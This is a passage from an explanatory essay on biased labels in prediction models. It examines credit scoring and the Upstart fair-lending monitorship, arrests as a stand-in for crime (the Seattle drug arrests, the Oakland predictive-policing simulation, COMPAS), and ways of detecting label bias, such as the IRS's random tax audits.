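where r is a group's refusal rate and e is the average error in the predictions for its refused members. Suppose two groups are equally able to repay, and the predictions are 10 points too pessimistic for refused applicants in both. If the lender refused 50% of one group and 20% of the other, the group with more refusals will appear three points less able to repay.

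### Noisier scores for some applicants

Blattner and Nelson studied refused mortgage applicants through their other debts, which most of them had. They checked whether the applicants fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years of applying. Among approved applicants, default on these debts predicted mortgage default well. The researchers used data on 50 million people from the credit bureau TransUnion, which they matched to property records and to marketing data on income and background.

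They then tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, had predicted these defaults. Its AUC, a measure of how well it ranks people by risk, was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. The score also explained 18% less of the variation in default risk for minority applicants and 16% less for the poorest quarter.

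A score can be noisier for a group because the model is badly fitted to that group or because the group's data contain less information. To find out which, Blattner and Nelson built models from the credit reports of 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 variables. Neither training a separate model for each group nor giving the smaller group more weight narrowed the gap in noise between groups by much. Differences in the credit reports explained about half of it. Minority and low-income applicants more often had few past loans, a short credit history, only one kind of credit or an earlier default. The rest of the gap was mostly among people with no past default, and Blattner and Nelson suggest that unequal reporting of defaults may partly explain this.

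Noise in a credit score can be enough to keep a group from getting loans, even if every default label is correct. Suppose that in both group A and group B, half the people have a 95% chance of repaying and the other half have a 65% chance. The lender earns $150 on a repaid loan and loses $850 on a default, so it breaks even when 85% of borrowers repay. A score sorts people into "safe" and "risky", and it is right 90% of the time in A but only 60% of the time in B. People scored as safe then repay 92% of the time in A but only 83% of the time in B, so a lender that knows how reliable the score is for each group will refuse everyone in B.

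The lender's predictions for B are calibrated and its decisions make financial sense, but half the group would have been good customers. If a fairness constraint required the lender to approve the "safe" half of B anyway, it would lose an average of $20 on each loan. If better data made the score as reliable for B as it is for A, the lender would earn $70 on each of these loans and would want to make them without being required to.

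To estimate the effect of better data, Blattner and Nelson modelled how mortgage lenders use credit scores alongside other information. US regulators periodically examine banks' lending in poorer areas, and banks lend more just before an examination. Blattner and Nelson used the additional borrowers to estimate how risky applicants at the edge of approval are. If a lender's information were worthless, these applicants would default as often as its average borrower, so a larger difference means the lender has better information. In the model, the standard deviation of the noise in credit scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for other applicants. Making scores equally precise for both groups cut the gaps in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants went to people whom lenders should have approved on financial grounds alone.

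These estimates assume that nothing else in the market would change and that the model is roughly right. Blattner and Nelson also had to infer people's race from their names and addresses. Most fairness audits of non-mortgage loans do the same, because US lenders are generally barred from collecting race for those loans. According to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026), the main effect of inferring race this way is to mix the groups together. If 20% of the people labelled Black are White and 10% of those labelled White are Black, a true gap of 10 points will appear as 7. But the errors also vary with the wealth and racial make-up of neighbourhoods, so they can also exaggerate a gap.

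### Biased features and biased labels

Noise makes a score less informative without pushing it in one direction. A feature can also be biased, for instance if credit files omit one group's cash income. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* uses synthetic data to study different kinds of bias separately.

Groups A and B each have 500 people with high incomes, 90% of whom repay, and 500 with low incomes, 60% of whom repay. The lender approves anyone with at least a 75% chance of repaying, and its model uses recorded income but not group. If the files wrongly list 200 of B's high earners as having low incomes, the lender approves 500 people in A and only 300 in B. The repayment labels are still correct and would expose the mistake, because among people listed as having low incomes, 69% of B would repay, compared with 60% of A. But the lender refuses all these people, so it never sees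 whether they would repay. It could find out by lending to a few of them at random.

Now suppose the incomes are right, but a careless loan servicer records a fifth of B's repayers as defaulters. The model predicts 81% for high earners in both groups, so the lender still approves the right people. But an auditor would see recorded repayment rates of 72% for B's approved borrowers and 90% for A's, and might conclude that the lender was too generous to B. If the developer then added a feature that revealed the group, such as postal district, the model would predict 72% for B's high earners and the lender would refuse them all. The model's predictions would then be calibrated to the recorded repayments but not to the true ones, as in the simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*.

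Differences in default rates between groups are hard to interpret. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) examined a financial technology company's funded loans and found that, at the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women slightly less often than men. The simplest explanation for the racial gap is that the company charged Black borrowers too little for their risk. If so, it had no hidden pool of underrated Black borrowers, at least among those it funded. Biased labels or noise could also produce the gap. In simulations by Blattner and Nelson, noise alone made groups with the same score default at different rates when their underlying risks differed.

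### When equal approvals cost money

More accurate predictions can widen the gaps between groups. Fuster and colleagues (2022) predicted default on US mortgages with both traditional statistical models and machine learning. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), machine learning was more accurate on average but produced larger racial disparities. A lender that returned to a traditional model to reduce these disparities would predict default less accurately. Unless the default records are biased, that loss of accuracy is real, though some of the disparity may come from sparse credit histories and high interest rates.

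The longest public argument about how much of this loss a lender should accept concerns Upstart. The company's machine-learning model approves and prices loans for partner banks and investors, using information such as where applicants studied. In 2020 two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, raised concerns that the education data would disadvantage people of colour. The groups and Upstart agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor the model with help from statisticians.

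Relman Colfax found no sign that any single input to Upstart's model was a close stand-in for race, but Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of White applicants'. It then looked for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that would serve Upstart's legitimate needs with a smaller gap. It tried many combinations of the existing inputs, retuned the model's settings, and found a model that would probably have qualified, but by then Upstart had updated its own.

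Upstart and Relman Colfax never agreed on how much worse an alternative model may perform. Upstart measures performance with a confidential error score. It divides its loans into parts, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. Relman Colfax calculated that the average score could vary by chance by about 10 points either way, and proposed accepting any alternative within that range. Upstart instead compares the two models on each part and checks whether one is consistently better.

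These methods can give opposite answers. Suppose the current model has errors of 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 on five parts of the data, and the alternative's error is 3 points higher on each part. The current model's average error is 500, with a standard error of about 7, so the alternative's average of 503 is well within one standard error. But Upstart's method would reject the alternative because it is worse on all five parts.

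Upstart has the better statistical argument. Some parts of the data are harder for any model to predict, and the resulting variation in scores is little evidence of which model is better. The monitor's range also depends on how much testing the company does. The monitor, Relman Colfax, calculated that the range would shrink from 10 points to about 5 with 15 tests, although the alternative model's true loss would be the same. Relman Colfax replies that a difference can be statistically certain and still too small to matter. That is a good point, but the limit for what matters should be set in money or defaults, and chance variation in test scores is a poor substitute.

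In one experiment by the monitor, Relman Colfax, the loss in accuracy nearly disappeared on newer loans. Relman Colfax trained a simplified version of the model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019, where the alternative did better on two of the five parts. This suggests that some of the original model's advantage came from patterns that didn't last. However, the monitor had used data up to 2021 to decide which inputs to drop, which gave the alternative an unfair advantage.

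The fourth and last report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), notes that Upstart's error score covers both default and early repayment, because a borrower who repays early pays less interest. When Relman Colfax looked only at default, a potential alternative model was essentially indistinguishable from the existing one. Most of the disputed accuracy therefore seems to have concerned how much interest investors would collect rather than who could repay. Investors have a legitimate reason to care about that, but a worse error score doesn't show that the lender has started approving people who can't afford their loans.

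Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations but refused this one because the company depends on outside investors who care a great deal about accuracy. Relman Colfax replied that a lender that insists on equal performance will rarely if ever adopt an alternative model, since developers tune the existing model to do well on that measure. Some other lenders tolerate a larger drop in accuracy. A bank might, for example, accept a 5% decline in a standard accuracy measure because it wouldn't rebuild an ageing model for a decline of that size.

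### US rules on disparate impact

The search for alternative models comes from US law on disparate impact, which covers practices that are neutral on their face but disadvantage a protected group without sufficient justification. A lender can defend a practice by showing that it serves a legitimate business need, but may still lose if a less discriminatory alternative would also serve that need. Courts have not settled how closely the alternative must match the original practice's performance.

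The main statute for most consumer loans is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) interprets in Regulation B. From 1977 the regulation included an "effects test" for disparate impact, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. In April 2026 the CFPB published a new version, in force since July 21, which states that the Act does not cover disparate impact. The agency had already stopped using the doctrine in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate impact, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

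*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) cautions that the courts may not accept the CFPB's reading. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers challenged the rule in federal court on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from one of the organisations representing them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second such suit. The rule also leaves unchanged the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under that Act in 2015.

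New Jersey has adopted its own rule on disparate impact, and the Mortgage Bankers Association is asking a federal court to strike it down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

Federal law still generally forbids lenders to use race in a credit model, so they can't openly set separate cut-offs for groups whose scores are noisier. The main exception is a special purpose credit programme, which offers loans to people who would otherwise be refused or pay more. Upstart proposed one during the monitorship, with lower rates for disadvantaged applicants based on where they lived, but the monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse it. The new Regulation B adds conditions to these programmes.

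## Can a model trained on arrests predict crime?

A model trained on arrests can predict some kinds of crime much better than others. Drug arrests are a poor guide to who uses drugs, because they depend heavily on which drugs the police look for and where. Arrests for serious violence are a better guide to who commits it, because Black and White people's shares of these arrests roughly match what victims report. But an assault is about twice as likely to lead to an arrest in some cities as in others.

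### From offence to arrest

A lender sees every missed payment on its own loans, but the police never learn of many crimes. For an offence to appear in the data as an arrest, somebody must report it or an officer must see it. The police must then identify a suspect and decide to make an arrest. (A model trained on convictions also depends on prosecutors and courts.) For a single offence,

Pr(arrest) = Pr(police learn of the offence) × Pr(arrest, if they know of it)

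*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites a national survey in which US victims had reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police. About half of the assaults in the paper's police records led to an arrest. If victims report assaults about as often as other violence, roughly one assault in five ends in an arrest.

Group differences can enter at either stage. People who distrust the police may not call them, or may refuse to help with an investigation. Officers find drug deals and traffic offences mainly where they patrol. They also solve fewer crimes by strangers, and local law sometimes requires them to make an arrest for domestic violence, while officers elsewhere can use their judgement. Police also arrest some innocent people, so arrest labels can include people who committed no crime as well as miss people who did. Corbett-Davies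 and Goel add that Black and White people who commit the same offence often face different chances of arrest and conviction, particularly for minor crimes such as drug use.

Courts also have a selective-labels problem, because they observe rearrest only for defendants they release. Some researchers get around it by using the random assignment of judges to cases.

### Drug arrests in Seattle

*Drug Use, Drug Possession Arrests, and the Question of Race* (Beckett, Nyrop and colleagues, 2005) compared the people Seattle police arrested for drug possession with the people who used the same drugs. The arrests came from police reports for January 1999 to April 2001. To measure drug use, the researchers surveyed 553 clients of the city's needle exchanges and collected records of admissions to publicly funded treatment. They left out patients sent to treatment by a court, because including them would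 carry over any bias in arrests. About 8% of Seattle's residents were Black.

| Drug | Black share of needle-exchange clients reporting it | Black share of treatment patients | Black share of possession arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crack cocaine | 16% | 47% | 63% |
| Marijuana | 6% | 28% | 36% |
| Methamphetamine | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| Heroin | 14% | 22% | 14% |

Needle exchanges miss many people who smoke crack or marijuana, and public treatment misses people who pay privately, who are more often White. Beckett and colleagues therefore expect the true Black share of users of these two drugs to lie between the estimates from the two sources. For both drugs, the Black share of arrests was higher than either estimate. For crack, the counts used in the paper's significance test give a treatment figure of 55% instead of 47%, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. For heroin, however, Black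 people made up a smaller share of arrests than of treatment patients, so a developer could not correct these records by assuming that every kind of drug arrest overstates Black drug use.

The choice of drug mattered more than the gaps within each row. Police made 3,058 arrests for possessing crack, more than for all other drugs combined. Crack accounted for 75% of possession arrests involving the four most serious drugs (crack, heroin, powder cocaine and methamphetamine), but the researchers estimated that it made up only a third of outdoor sales of those drugs. If police had made arrests for the four drugs in proportion to those sales, and the racial make-up of arrests for each drug had stayed the same, Black people would have made up about 32% of those arrested, instead of 51%.

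Beckett and colleagues found no convincing race-neutral reason for the focus on crack. Police found guns in 2.3% of crack arrests and 25.9% of heroin arrests, and heroin caused more overdose deaths than cocaine. The police preference for outdoor arrests explained part of the disparity, since Black people made up 50% of those arrested outdoors and 38.5% of those arrested indoors. But the researchers spent 100 hours watching two open-air drug markets, and in one, in the Capitol Hill neighbourhood, 3% of the buyers they saw were Black, compared with 20.5% of the people police arrested there for possession.

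The sales estimate is rough. It combines national figures on drug use, adjusted for Seattle, with interviews in which arrested men said how often they bought each drug. Seattle is also unusual in its drug markets and its small Black population, and some people arrested for possession may have been dealers. But the conclusion doesn't depend on any single source, and a later study of drug dealing in the city supports it. Beckett, Nyrop and Pfingst (2006), in *Race, Drugs, and Policing*, found that 64% of people arrested for delivering drugs were Black, and attributed the disparity partly to police policies.

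### Predictive policing in Oakland

When police use such records to decide where to patrol, later records can become more biased. Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this for Oakland, California, in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They used an artificial population matching the city's demographics and a national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a grid. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city and about equally common in each racial group. But police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two clusters of mostly non-White, low-income neighbourhoods as in other areas.

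Lum and Isaac then ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold crime-prediction software to police departments. The algorithm uses the type, place and time of past recorded crimes to forecast the next day's crime in each square, and marks the squares with the highest forecasts for extra patrols. They gave it Oakland's drug-crime records and noted which squares it would have chosen on each day of 2011. Black residents would have experienced the extra patrols at about twice the rate of White residents.

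That simulation assumed that extra patrols did not change how many crimes the police recorded. In another, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the recorded crimes in every targeted square and fed the results back into the algorithm. Its forecasts for the targeted squares rose further and further above those for other squares.

A simpler case shows how this can happen even when the records start out right. Two districts have equal amounts of drug crime, and police normally record 10 offences a day in each. One day they happen to record 11 in the first district, so the algorithm sends an extra patrol there, which raises that district's daily count to 12. The second district's count stays at 10, so the patrol never moves, and the records continue to show 20% more crime in the first district even though the actual amounts are equal.

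The simulation has serious limits as evidence about real policing. The Markup (2021) notes that it did not use actual PredPol predictions, and the company doesn't forecast drug crime. PredPol told Mic, in *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that officers can enforce drug laws selectively. That is a fair defence of the product, but in making it the company concedes Lum and Isaac's main point about drug records.

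Another objection is that people don't always use drugs where they live, so a map of users' homes may not be a map of drug crime. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social events, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession rather than sales. This makes homes a reasonable approximation, though they leave out drug use at parties and nightclubs. Lum also pointed out that the feedback result doesn't depend on the map. However, the 20% figure does affect the result, and the researchers chose that figure rather than measuring it.

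Field experiments in Los Angeles found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between predictive patrols and ordinary ones. The software apparently made arrests no more unequal than they already were. But comparing arrests under the two kinds of patrol can't show whether either kind matched the pattern of crime.

### Violent crime

Violent crimes usually have a victim who can describe the offender, so researchers can check arrests against a source that doesn't depend on police activity. *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021) compared US arrests with a government survey of 151,055 households that asks about crimes whether or not anyone reported them to the police. The report defines "serious" violence as rape, robbery and aggravated assault, and its figures exclude murder.

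| | Share of offenders, according to victims | Share of offenders in incidents reported to police | Share of arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nonfatal violence: Black | 29% | 35% | 33% |
| All nonfatal violence: White | 52% | 48% | 46% |
| Serious violence: Black | 36% | 43% | 36% |
| Serious violence: White | 44% | 41% | 39% |

For serious violence, neither White nor Black people's share of arrests differed significantly from their share of offenders. For all nonfatal violence, White people made up a significantly smaller share of arrests than of offenders, while the difference for Black people was within the survey's margin of error. Hispanic people made up 12% of offenders in serious incidents reported to police but 21% of arrests. Beck cautions that some victims can't tell whether an offender is Hispanic, which would make the 12% figure too low.

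Fogliato and colleagues looked more closely at what happens after the police learn of a crime. They analyzed about 3.5 million violent incidents that police agencies in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Every incident had one victim and one offender, each listed as Black or White.

| Offence | Incidents leading to arrest, White offenders | Incidents leading to arrest, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
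| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

In these records, police were less likely to arrest a Black offender than a White one, and the gap was wide for robbery and assault. Seattle's crack arrests showed the opposite pattern. A developer who assumed that arrests exaggerate Black violence and lowered Black defendants' scores to compensate would probably have made the errors larger.

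Most of the gap comes from differences between places. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. If each area had 1,000 recorded assaults and its police arrested both groups at the same rate, the combined arrest rate would still be 37% for Black offenders and 48% for White offenders. Detroit has the same effect on Michigan's figures. When Fogliato and colleagues compared offenders within each state, the average gap for simple assault fell from 13 percentage points to 6.

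They suggest that police may make fewer arrests where more offenders are Black because departments put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or because residents who distrust the police are less willing to help. The records can't show whether either explanation is correct, and the pattern may only reflect differences in how agencies record crimes. For example, an agency that submits only incidents that led to an arrest would appear to solve nearly every crime.

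Fogliato and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of race by adjusting for the victim's characteristics, weapons, injuries, location and other circumstances. The odds of arrest were still about 27% higher for White offenders in robberies, but only 3% to 4% higher in assaults. The direction of the difference changed when the researchers gave more weight to different kinds of cases. For instance, White offenders seemed less likely to be arrested for simple assaults on Black victims. The researchers also cite a study of crimes that Black and White offenders committed together, in which police were slightly more likely to arrest the Black offenders.

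The victim survey doesn't show the same gap between reported crimes and arrests. However, it covers the whole country and includes crimes with several offenders, whereas Fogliato and colleagues studied 16 states, left those crimes out and counted most Hispanic offenders as White. The survey does suggest a difference in which crimes are reported to the police, because the Black share of offenders rises from 29% among all incidents to 35% among reported ones. According to Fogliato and colleagues, Black victims generally report crimes more often, and most violence is between people of the same race. More reporting and fewer arrests per report would bias arrest data in opposite directions, so the two effects may partly cancel out in national totals but still leave large errors in particular cities.

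These errors grow when a court asks whether a defendant will be arrested at all over a period of years. If someone commits n offences and each has an independent chance q of leading to an arrest, the chance of at least one arrest is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Someone who commits two assaults known to the police has a 45% chance of being arrested at Memphis's arrest rate and a 79% chance at Nashville's. A model trained on arrests from across Tennessee would therefore rate people in Nashville as more dangerous. If its data did not include the city, it would instead give higher ratings to people who resemble Nashville's offenders.

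### COMPAS and the case for violent arrests

The dispute over COMPAS made rearrest the standard test of fairness for risk scores. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that among Broward County defendants who were not rearrested, the tool wrongly flagged a larger share of Black defendants than of White ones. Critics replied that the tool's predictions were about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova's formula shows that both findings can be true when rearrest rates differ between the groups. But both sides counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the arrest record, so a flagged defendant who committed a robbery but wasn't arrested for it counted as a false alarm. Fogliato and colleagues complain that much of the later research treated the same records as the truth.

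In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend a partial remedy, predicting arrests for violence instead of arrests for minor crime. The evidence supports this choice because victims' reports and arrests give similar racial shares for serious violence, and police records show no general tendency to arrest Black violent offenders more readily. Officers also have less freedom to ignore a violent crime than a drug deal.

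In Broward, about 21% of Black defendants and 12% of White defendants were rearrested for a violent offence, according to Corbett-Davies and Goel. If both groups committed violent crimes at the same rate, police would have to be about 1.75 times as likely to arrest Black offenders as White offenders to produce this gap. Comparing each group's share of arrests with its share of offenders in Beck's national figures puts this ratio at about 1.3 for all nonfatal violence and 1.1 for serious violence. The ratio is below one in Fogliato and colleagues' figures. Broward could differ from the rest of the country, but unequal arrests probably explain only part of the gap there. The earlier estimates of what is lost under fairness constraints in Broward also used arrests for violent offences, so they rest on better labels than most work with the COMPAS data.

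The argument is weaker for comparisons that don't involve race. Across all the incidents in the 16 states, about 24% of rapes and 50% of aggravated assaults led to an arrest. If two defendants each have a 30% chance of committing one more violent crime that the police learn of, and the first's would be a rape and the second's an aggravated assault, their chances of a new arrest are about 7% and 15%. A model that predicts "violent rearrest" would therefore rate the first defendant as about half as risky as the second. Fogliato and colleagues recommend either correcting for the difference in arrest rates or predicting one type of crime at a time.

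Improving the label also doesn't fix the inputs. A model that predicts violent arrests may still use the number of past arrests, including drug arrests. If police arrest casual drug users in one group but only heavy users in the other, a past drug arrest is a weaker predictor of violence in the first group. As with family history of cancer, letting the model weigh this input differently for each group can fix the problem only if the label is accurate.

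### When more information makes predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that adding a feature can make predictions of the true outcome worse when the label is biased. Their main example of such a feature is the neighbourhood where someone lives.

If two people have the same arrest record, the one from the more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer crimes, because a crime there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If people's behaviour is fairly stable, that person will probably commit fewer crimes in future too, but is still more likely to be rearrested.

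In an invented example, two neighbourhoods each have 500 people who commit four offences a year and 500 who commit one. Police make an arrest for 50% of offences in the heavily policed neighbourhood and 10% in the other.

| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| People arrested at least once this year | 719 | 222 |
| Share of them who commit four offences a year | 65% | 77% |
| Average offences by them next year | 3.0 | 3.3 |
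| Share of them rearrested next year | 79% | 29% |

A model that uses only the arrest record gives everyone in the table the same score, which is nearly right. A model that also uses the neighbourhood predicts rearrest much better, but it rates the people who commit slightly fewer crimes as far more dangerous.

The theorem states when this happens. Let X be the features a model already has and Z the extra one. Let P be the model's prediction of the label with Z, and P₀ its prediction without Z. For the true outcome T,

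E[(P − T)²] − E[(P₀ − T)²] = E[Var(P | X)] − 2·E[Cov(P, T | X)]

The left side is the increase in squared error from adding Z. The first term on the right measures how far Z spreads out the predictions for people who otherwise look the same. That spread always adds error unless it follows the truth. The second term measures how well it does so. If Z moves predictions in the wrong direction, the second term is negative and the error must increase.

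When the prediction is linear in Z, let c be the slope of the recorded label on Z, and b the slope of the true outcome on Z, both among people with the same X. Adding Z increases the error by c(c − 2b) times the variance of Z that X doesn't explain. Adding Z therefore does harm whenever b and c have opposite signs, the case Zanger-Tishler and colleagues emphasise. It also does harm when b is zero, or has the same sign as c but is less than half as large, as when a neighbourhood has slightly more crime than others but far more arrests.

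Zanger-Tishler and colleagues simulated data in which neighbourhood affects arrests directly and may also affect behaviour. In their equations, with the settings they chose, the slopes have opposite signs only when the correlation between neighbourhood and behaviour is below about 0.09. Above that point, the model without neighbourhood still predicts behaviour better until the correlation reaches about 0.38. The model with neighbourhood always predicts arrests better, so a test against the recorded label would never show that it predicts behaviour worse.

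Someone in Memphis with two arrests for assault has probably committed more assaults than someone in Nashville with the same record, because a smaller share of assaults in Memphis lead to arrest. For the same reason, the Memphis defendant is less likely to be arrested for the next assault, so a model trained on arrests and given the city would tend to score that defendant lower. Leaving out the city avoids that mistake but discards information that a developer who knew the two arrest rates could use to correct both records.

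### Tests on felony cases and patients

To see whether the theorem mattered in realistic data, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used 25,918 felony cases from a large US county between 2013 and 2019. They trained one model to predict rearrest from age and number of past arrests. They trained another with the same inputs plus whether the arrest took place in a police district with unusually many arrests.

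Nobody knows which of these people committed new crimes, so the researchers simulated it. They gave each person a probability of offending whose log-odds were

−1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρZ

where Z is 1 for a district with many arrests and 0 elsewhere. The number ρ says how much more or less likely people from such districts are to offend than others of the same age with the same number of arrests. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, the chance of offending is 43% in other districts. In a district with many arrests, it is 21% if ρ is −1 and 67% if ρ is +1.

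The model without location predicted the simulated crimes better when ρ was negative, and the model with location did better when ρ was positive and large enough. The real records contain no information about ρ, so the test can't determine whether this county should leave location out. That depends on an assumption about crime that can't be checked by measuring accuracy on rearrest. A negative ρ is plausible if those districts have many arrests mainly because they have many police, and a positive ρ is plausible if they have many arrests mainly because they have more crime.

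The health test is stronger because the data include a measure of illness as well as the proxy, medical spending. Using the data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released from the hospital study, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict spending. One used 150 predictors, including past spending, age, sex and race, and the other used only the 128 that described patients' current health. They then counted how many of each model's selected patients had at least three chronic conditions in the following year.

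The model with 128 predictors found more high-need patients at every programme size tested, and it also selected more Black patients. Past spending helps a model predict future spending, but it also carries the effects of whatever kept some sick patients from getting care into the predictions. The accuracy gain came entirely from removing features, without a fairness constraint or a change to the label.

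The released data are synthetic records that imitate those of real patients while protecting their privacy. A hospital can train a model directly on its count of chronic conditions, but a court has no comparable record of crimes. The court therefore has to justify including or excluding a defendant's neighbourhood as an input with outside evidence about how the police work there.

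## How can one find out whether labels are biased?

Nobody can tell from recorded data alone whether the labels are biased, because the same data can come from a population where the labels are right or one where they are wrong. The best outside evidence is a more accurate measurement of the outcome for a random sample of people. Without one, an analyst can still work out how wrong the labels would have to be to reverse a conclusion.

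### Two populations with the same record

In the earlier example of 4,000 people, the record missed half of group B's 500 positives, and an equal-opportunity constraint lowered recorded accuracy by 1.25 points but raised true accuracy by 10 points. Suppose instead that the record was correct and B had only 250 positives. The data would be the same, so training would produce the same models with the same recorded scores, but the constraint would lower true accuracy by 1.25 points.

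For people in B with features x, the data reveal only a product:

Pr(L = 1 | x) = Pr(T = 1 | x) × (1 − ν)

where ν is the share of true positives that the record misses. A recorded rate of 45% could be a true rate of 90% with half missed, 60% with a quarter missed, or 45% with none missed. More data of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the product, but wouldn't separate the two factors.

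Some methods appear to avoid this problem. In *A Probabilistic Approach to Fairness under Label Bias*, Anchlia and Choi infer a hidden "fair" label for each person from the features, group and recorded label. They can do this because they assume that the fair label is unrelated to group, which means that base rates are equal. On artificial data, the inferred labels were right at least 90% of the time. On the COMPAS records, they matched the recorded labels 98% of the time. Anchlia and Choi find this reassuring, but agreement between the inferred and recorded labels can't show that either set is correct. In the example, the method would attribute the gap between A and B to biased labels in both populations.

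In *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2023) train a separate model for each group and remove labels that conflict with its predictions. They drop a negative label if the person's predicted chance of a positive label is at least the average among the group's recorded positives, and a positive label if that chance is no higher than the average among the group's recorded negatives. For B in the example, those averages are 41% and about 20%. The method would therefore drop all 275 negative labels among the 500 people with a recorded chance of 45%, and a model trained on the remaining data would accept all 500. Accepting them is right if the record missed half of B's positives, but wrong if the record was correct.

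Ceccon and colleagues also propose measures that detect biases without information from outside the dataset. Any such measure must give the same result in both populations, so it can identify a dataset that deserves checking but can't establish that the labels are wrong. Blum and Stangl explicitly assume equal base rates, and note that for some crimes there is evidence of similar offending in groups with very different arrest rates. That evidence has to come from outside the arrest records.

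### A better label for a sample

The most direct check is to measure the outcome again, with a better method, for a random sample of people. An analyst can then treat the new labels as the true outcomes and check whether groups differ in the share of actual positives originally recorded as negative, or in the share of actual negatives originally recorded as positive.

Large errors show up even in small samples. If the record in the example missed half of B's positives, a third of B's 750 recorded negatives are really positive. The chance that a random sample of 20 recorded negatives would include none of these is less than 1 in 3,000. But distinguishing an error rate of 10% from one of 15% would take several hundred people in each group.

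The sample has to be random, which the hospital's laboratory results were not, since doctors chose whom to test. The better label can be quite inaccurate and still expose bias, but its errors have to be unrelated to those in the old one. Suppose a manager fails half of B's good applicants, and a second manager re-marks everyone. If the second manager fails the same half, the two agree and the check shows no bias. If the second manager instead fails half of them independently of the first, everyone the second manager passes is still good, and the check correctly shows that the first manager failed half of those people.

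### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has an unusually good check of this kind. Most of its audits target returns that look wrong, so they don't show whether other returns are accurate. But about 2% are research audits of randomly selected taxpayers, in which examiners check the return almost line by line. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) combines 71,878 research audits with data on 148 million returns and about 780,000 ordinary audits.

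The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers used names and neighbourhoods to estimate each taxpayer's probability of being Black. They calculated the racial gap in audit rates in two ways. Weighting taxpayers by this probability gave a gap of 0.81 percentage points, which is too low if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same estimated probability. A regression of audits on the probability gave 1.34 points, which is too high if, among people of the same race, the IRS audits those with higher estimated probabilities more often. Voter records from North Carolina, which include self-reported race, indicated that both conditions held. The true gap should therefore lie between the two figures, which means the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

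Most of the gap was among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers. The IRS uses software to select most of the claimants it audits, and the software doesn't use race. The random audits showed that differences in underreporting couldn't explain the whole gap, because the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants at every level of underreporting.

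The researchers then used the randomly audited returns to simulate other ways of choosing whom to audit, keeping the total number of audits of claimants the same.

| How the IRS chooses claimants to audit | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
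| Largest predicted underreporting of all tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underreporting of all tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The gap between Black and other taxpayers reverses depending on whether the target is overclaimed credits or unreported tax. Among claimants, 27% of Black taxpayers claimed a child who didn't meet the rules, compared with 16% of others, and such mistakes lead to large overclaims of credits. The people with the most unreported tax had hidden business income, and they were disproportionately not Black.

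As in the hospital study, whether the new target looks less accurate depends on which outcome the test measures. Changing the target from predicted overclaims to predicted total underreporting would reduce the overclaimed credits found per audited return from $5,144 to $2,174, but raise the total underreporting found from $5,952 to $10,164.

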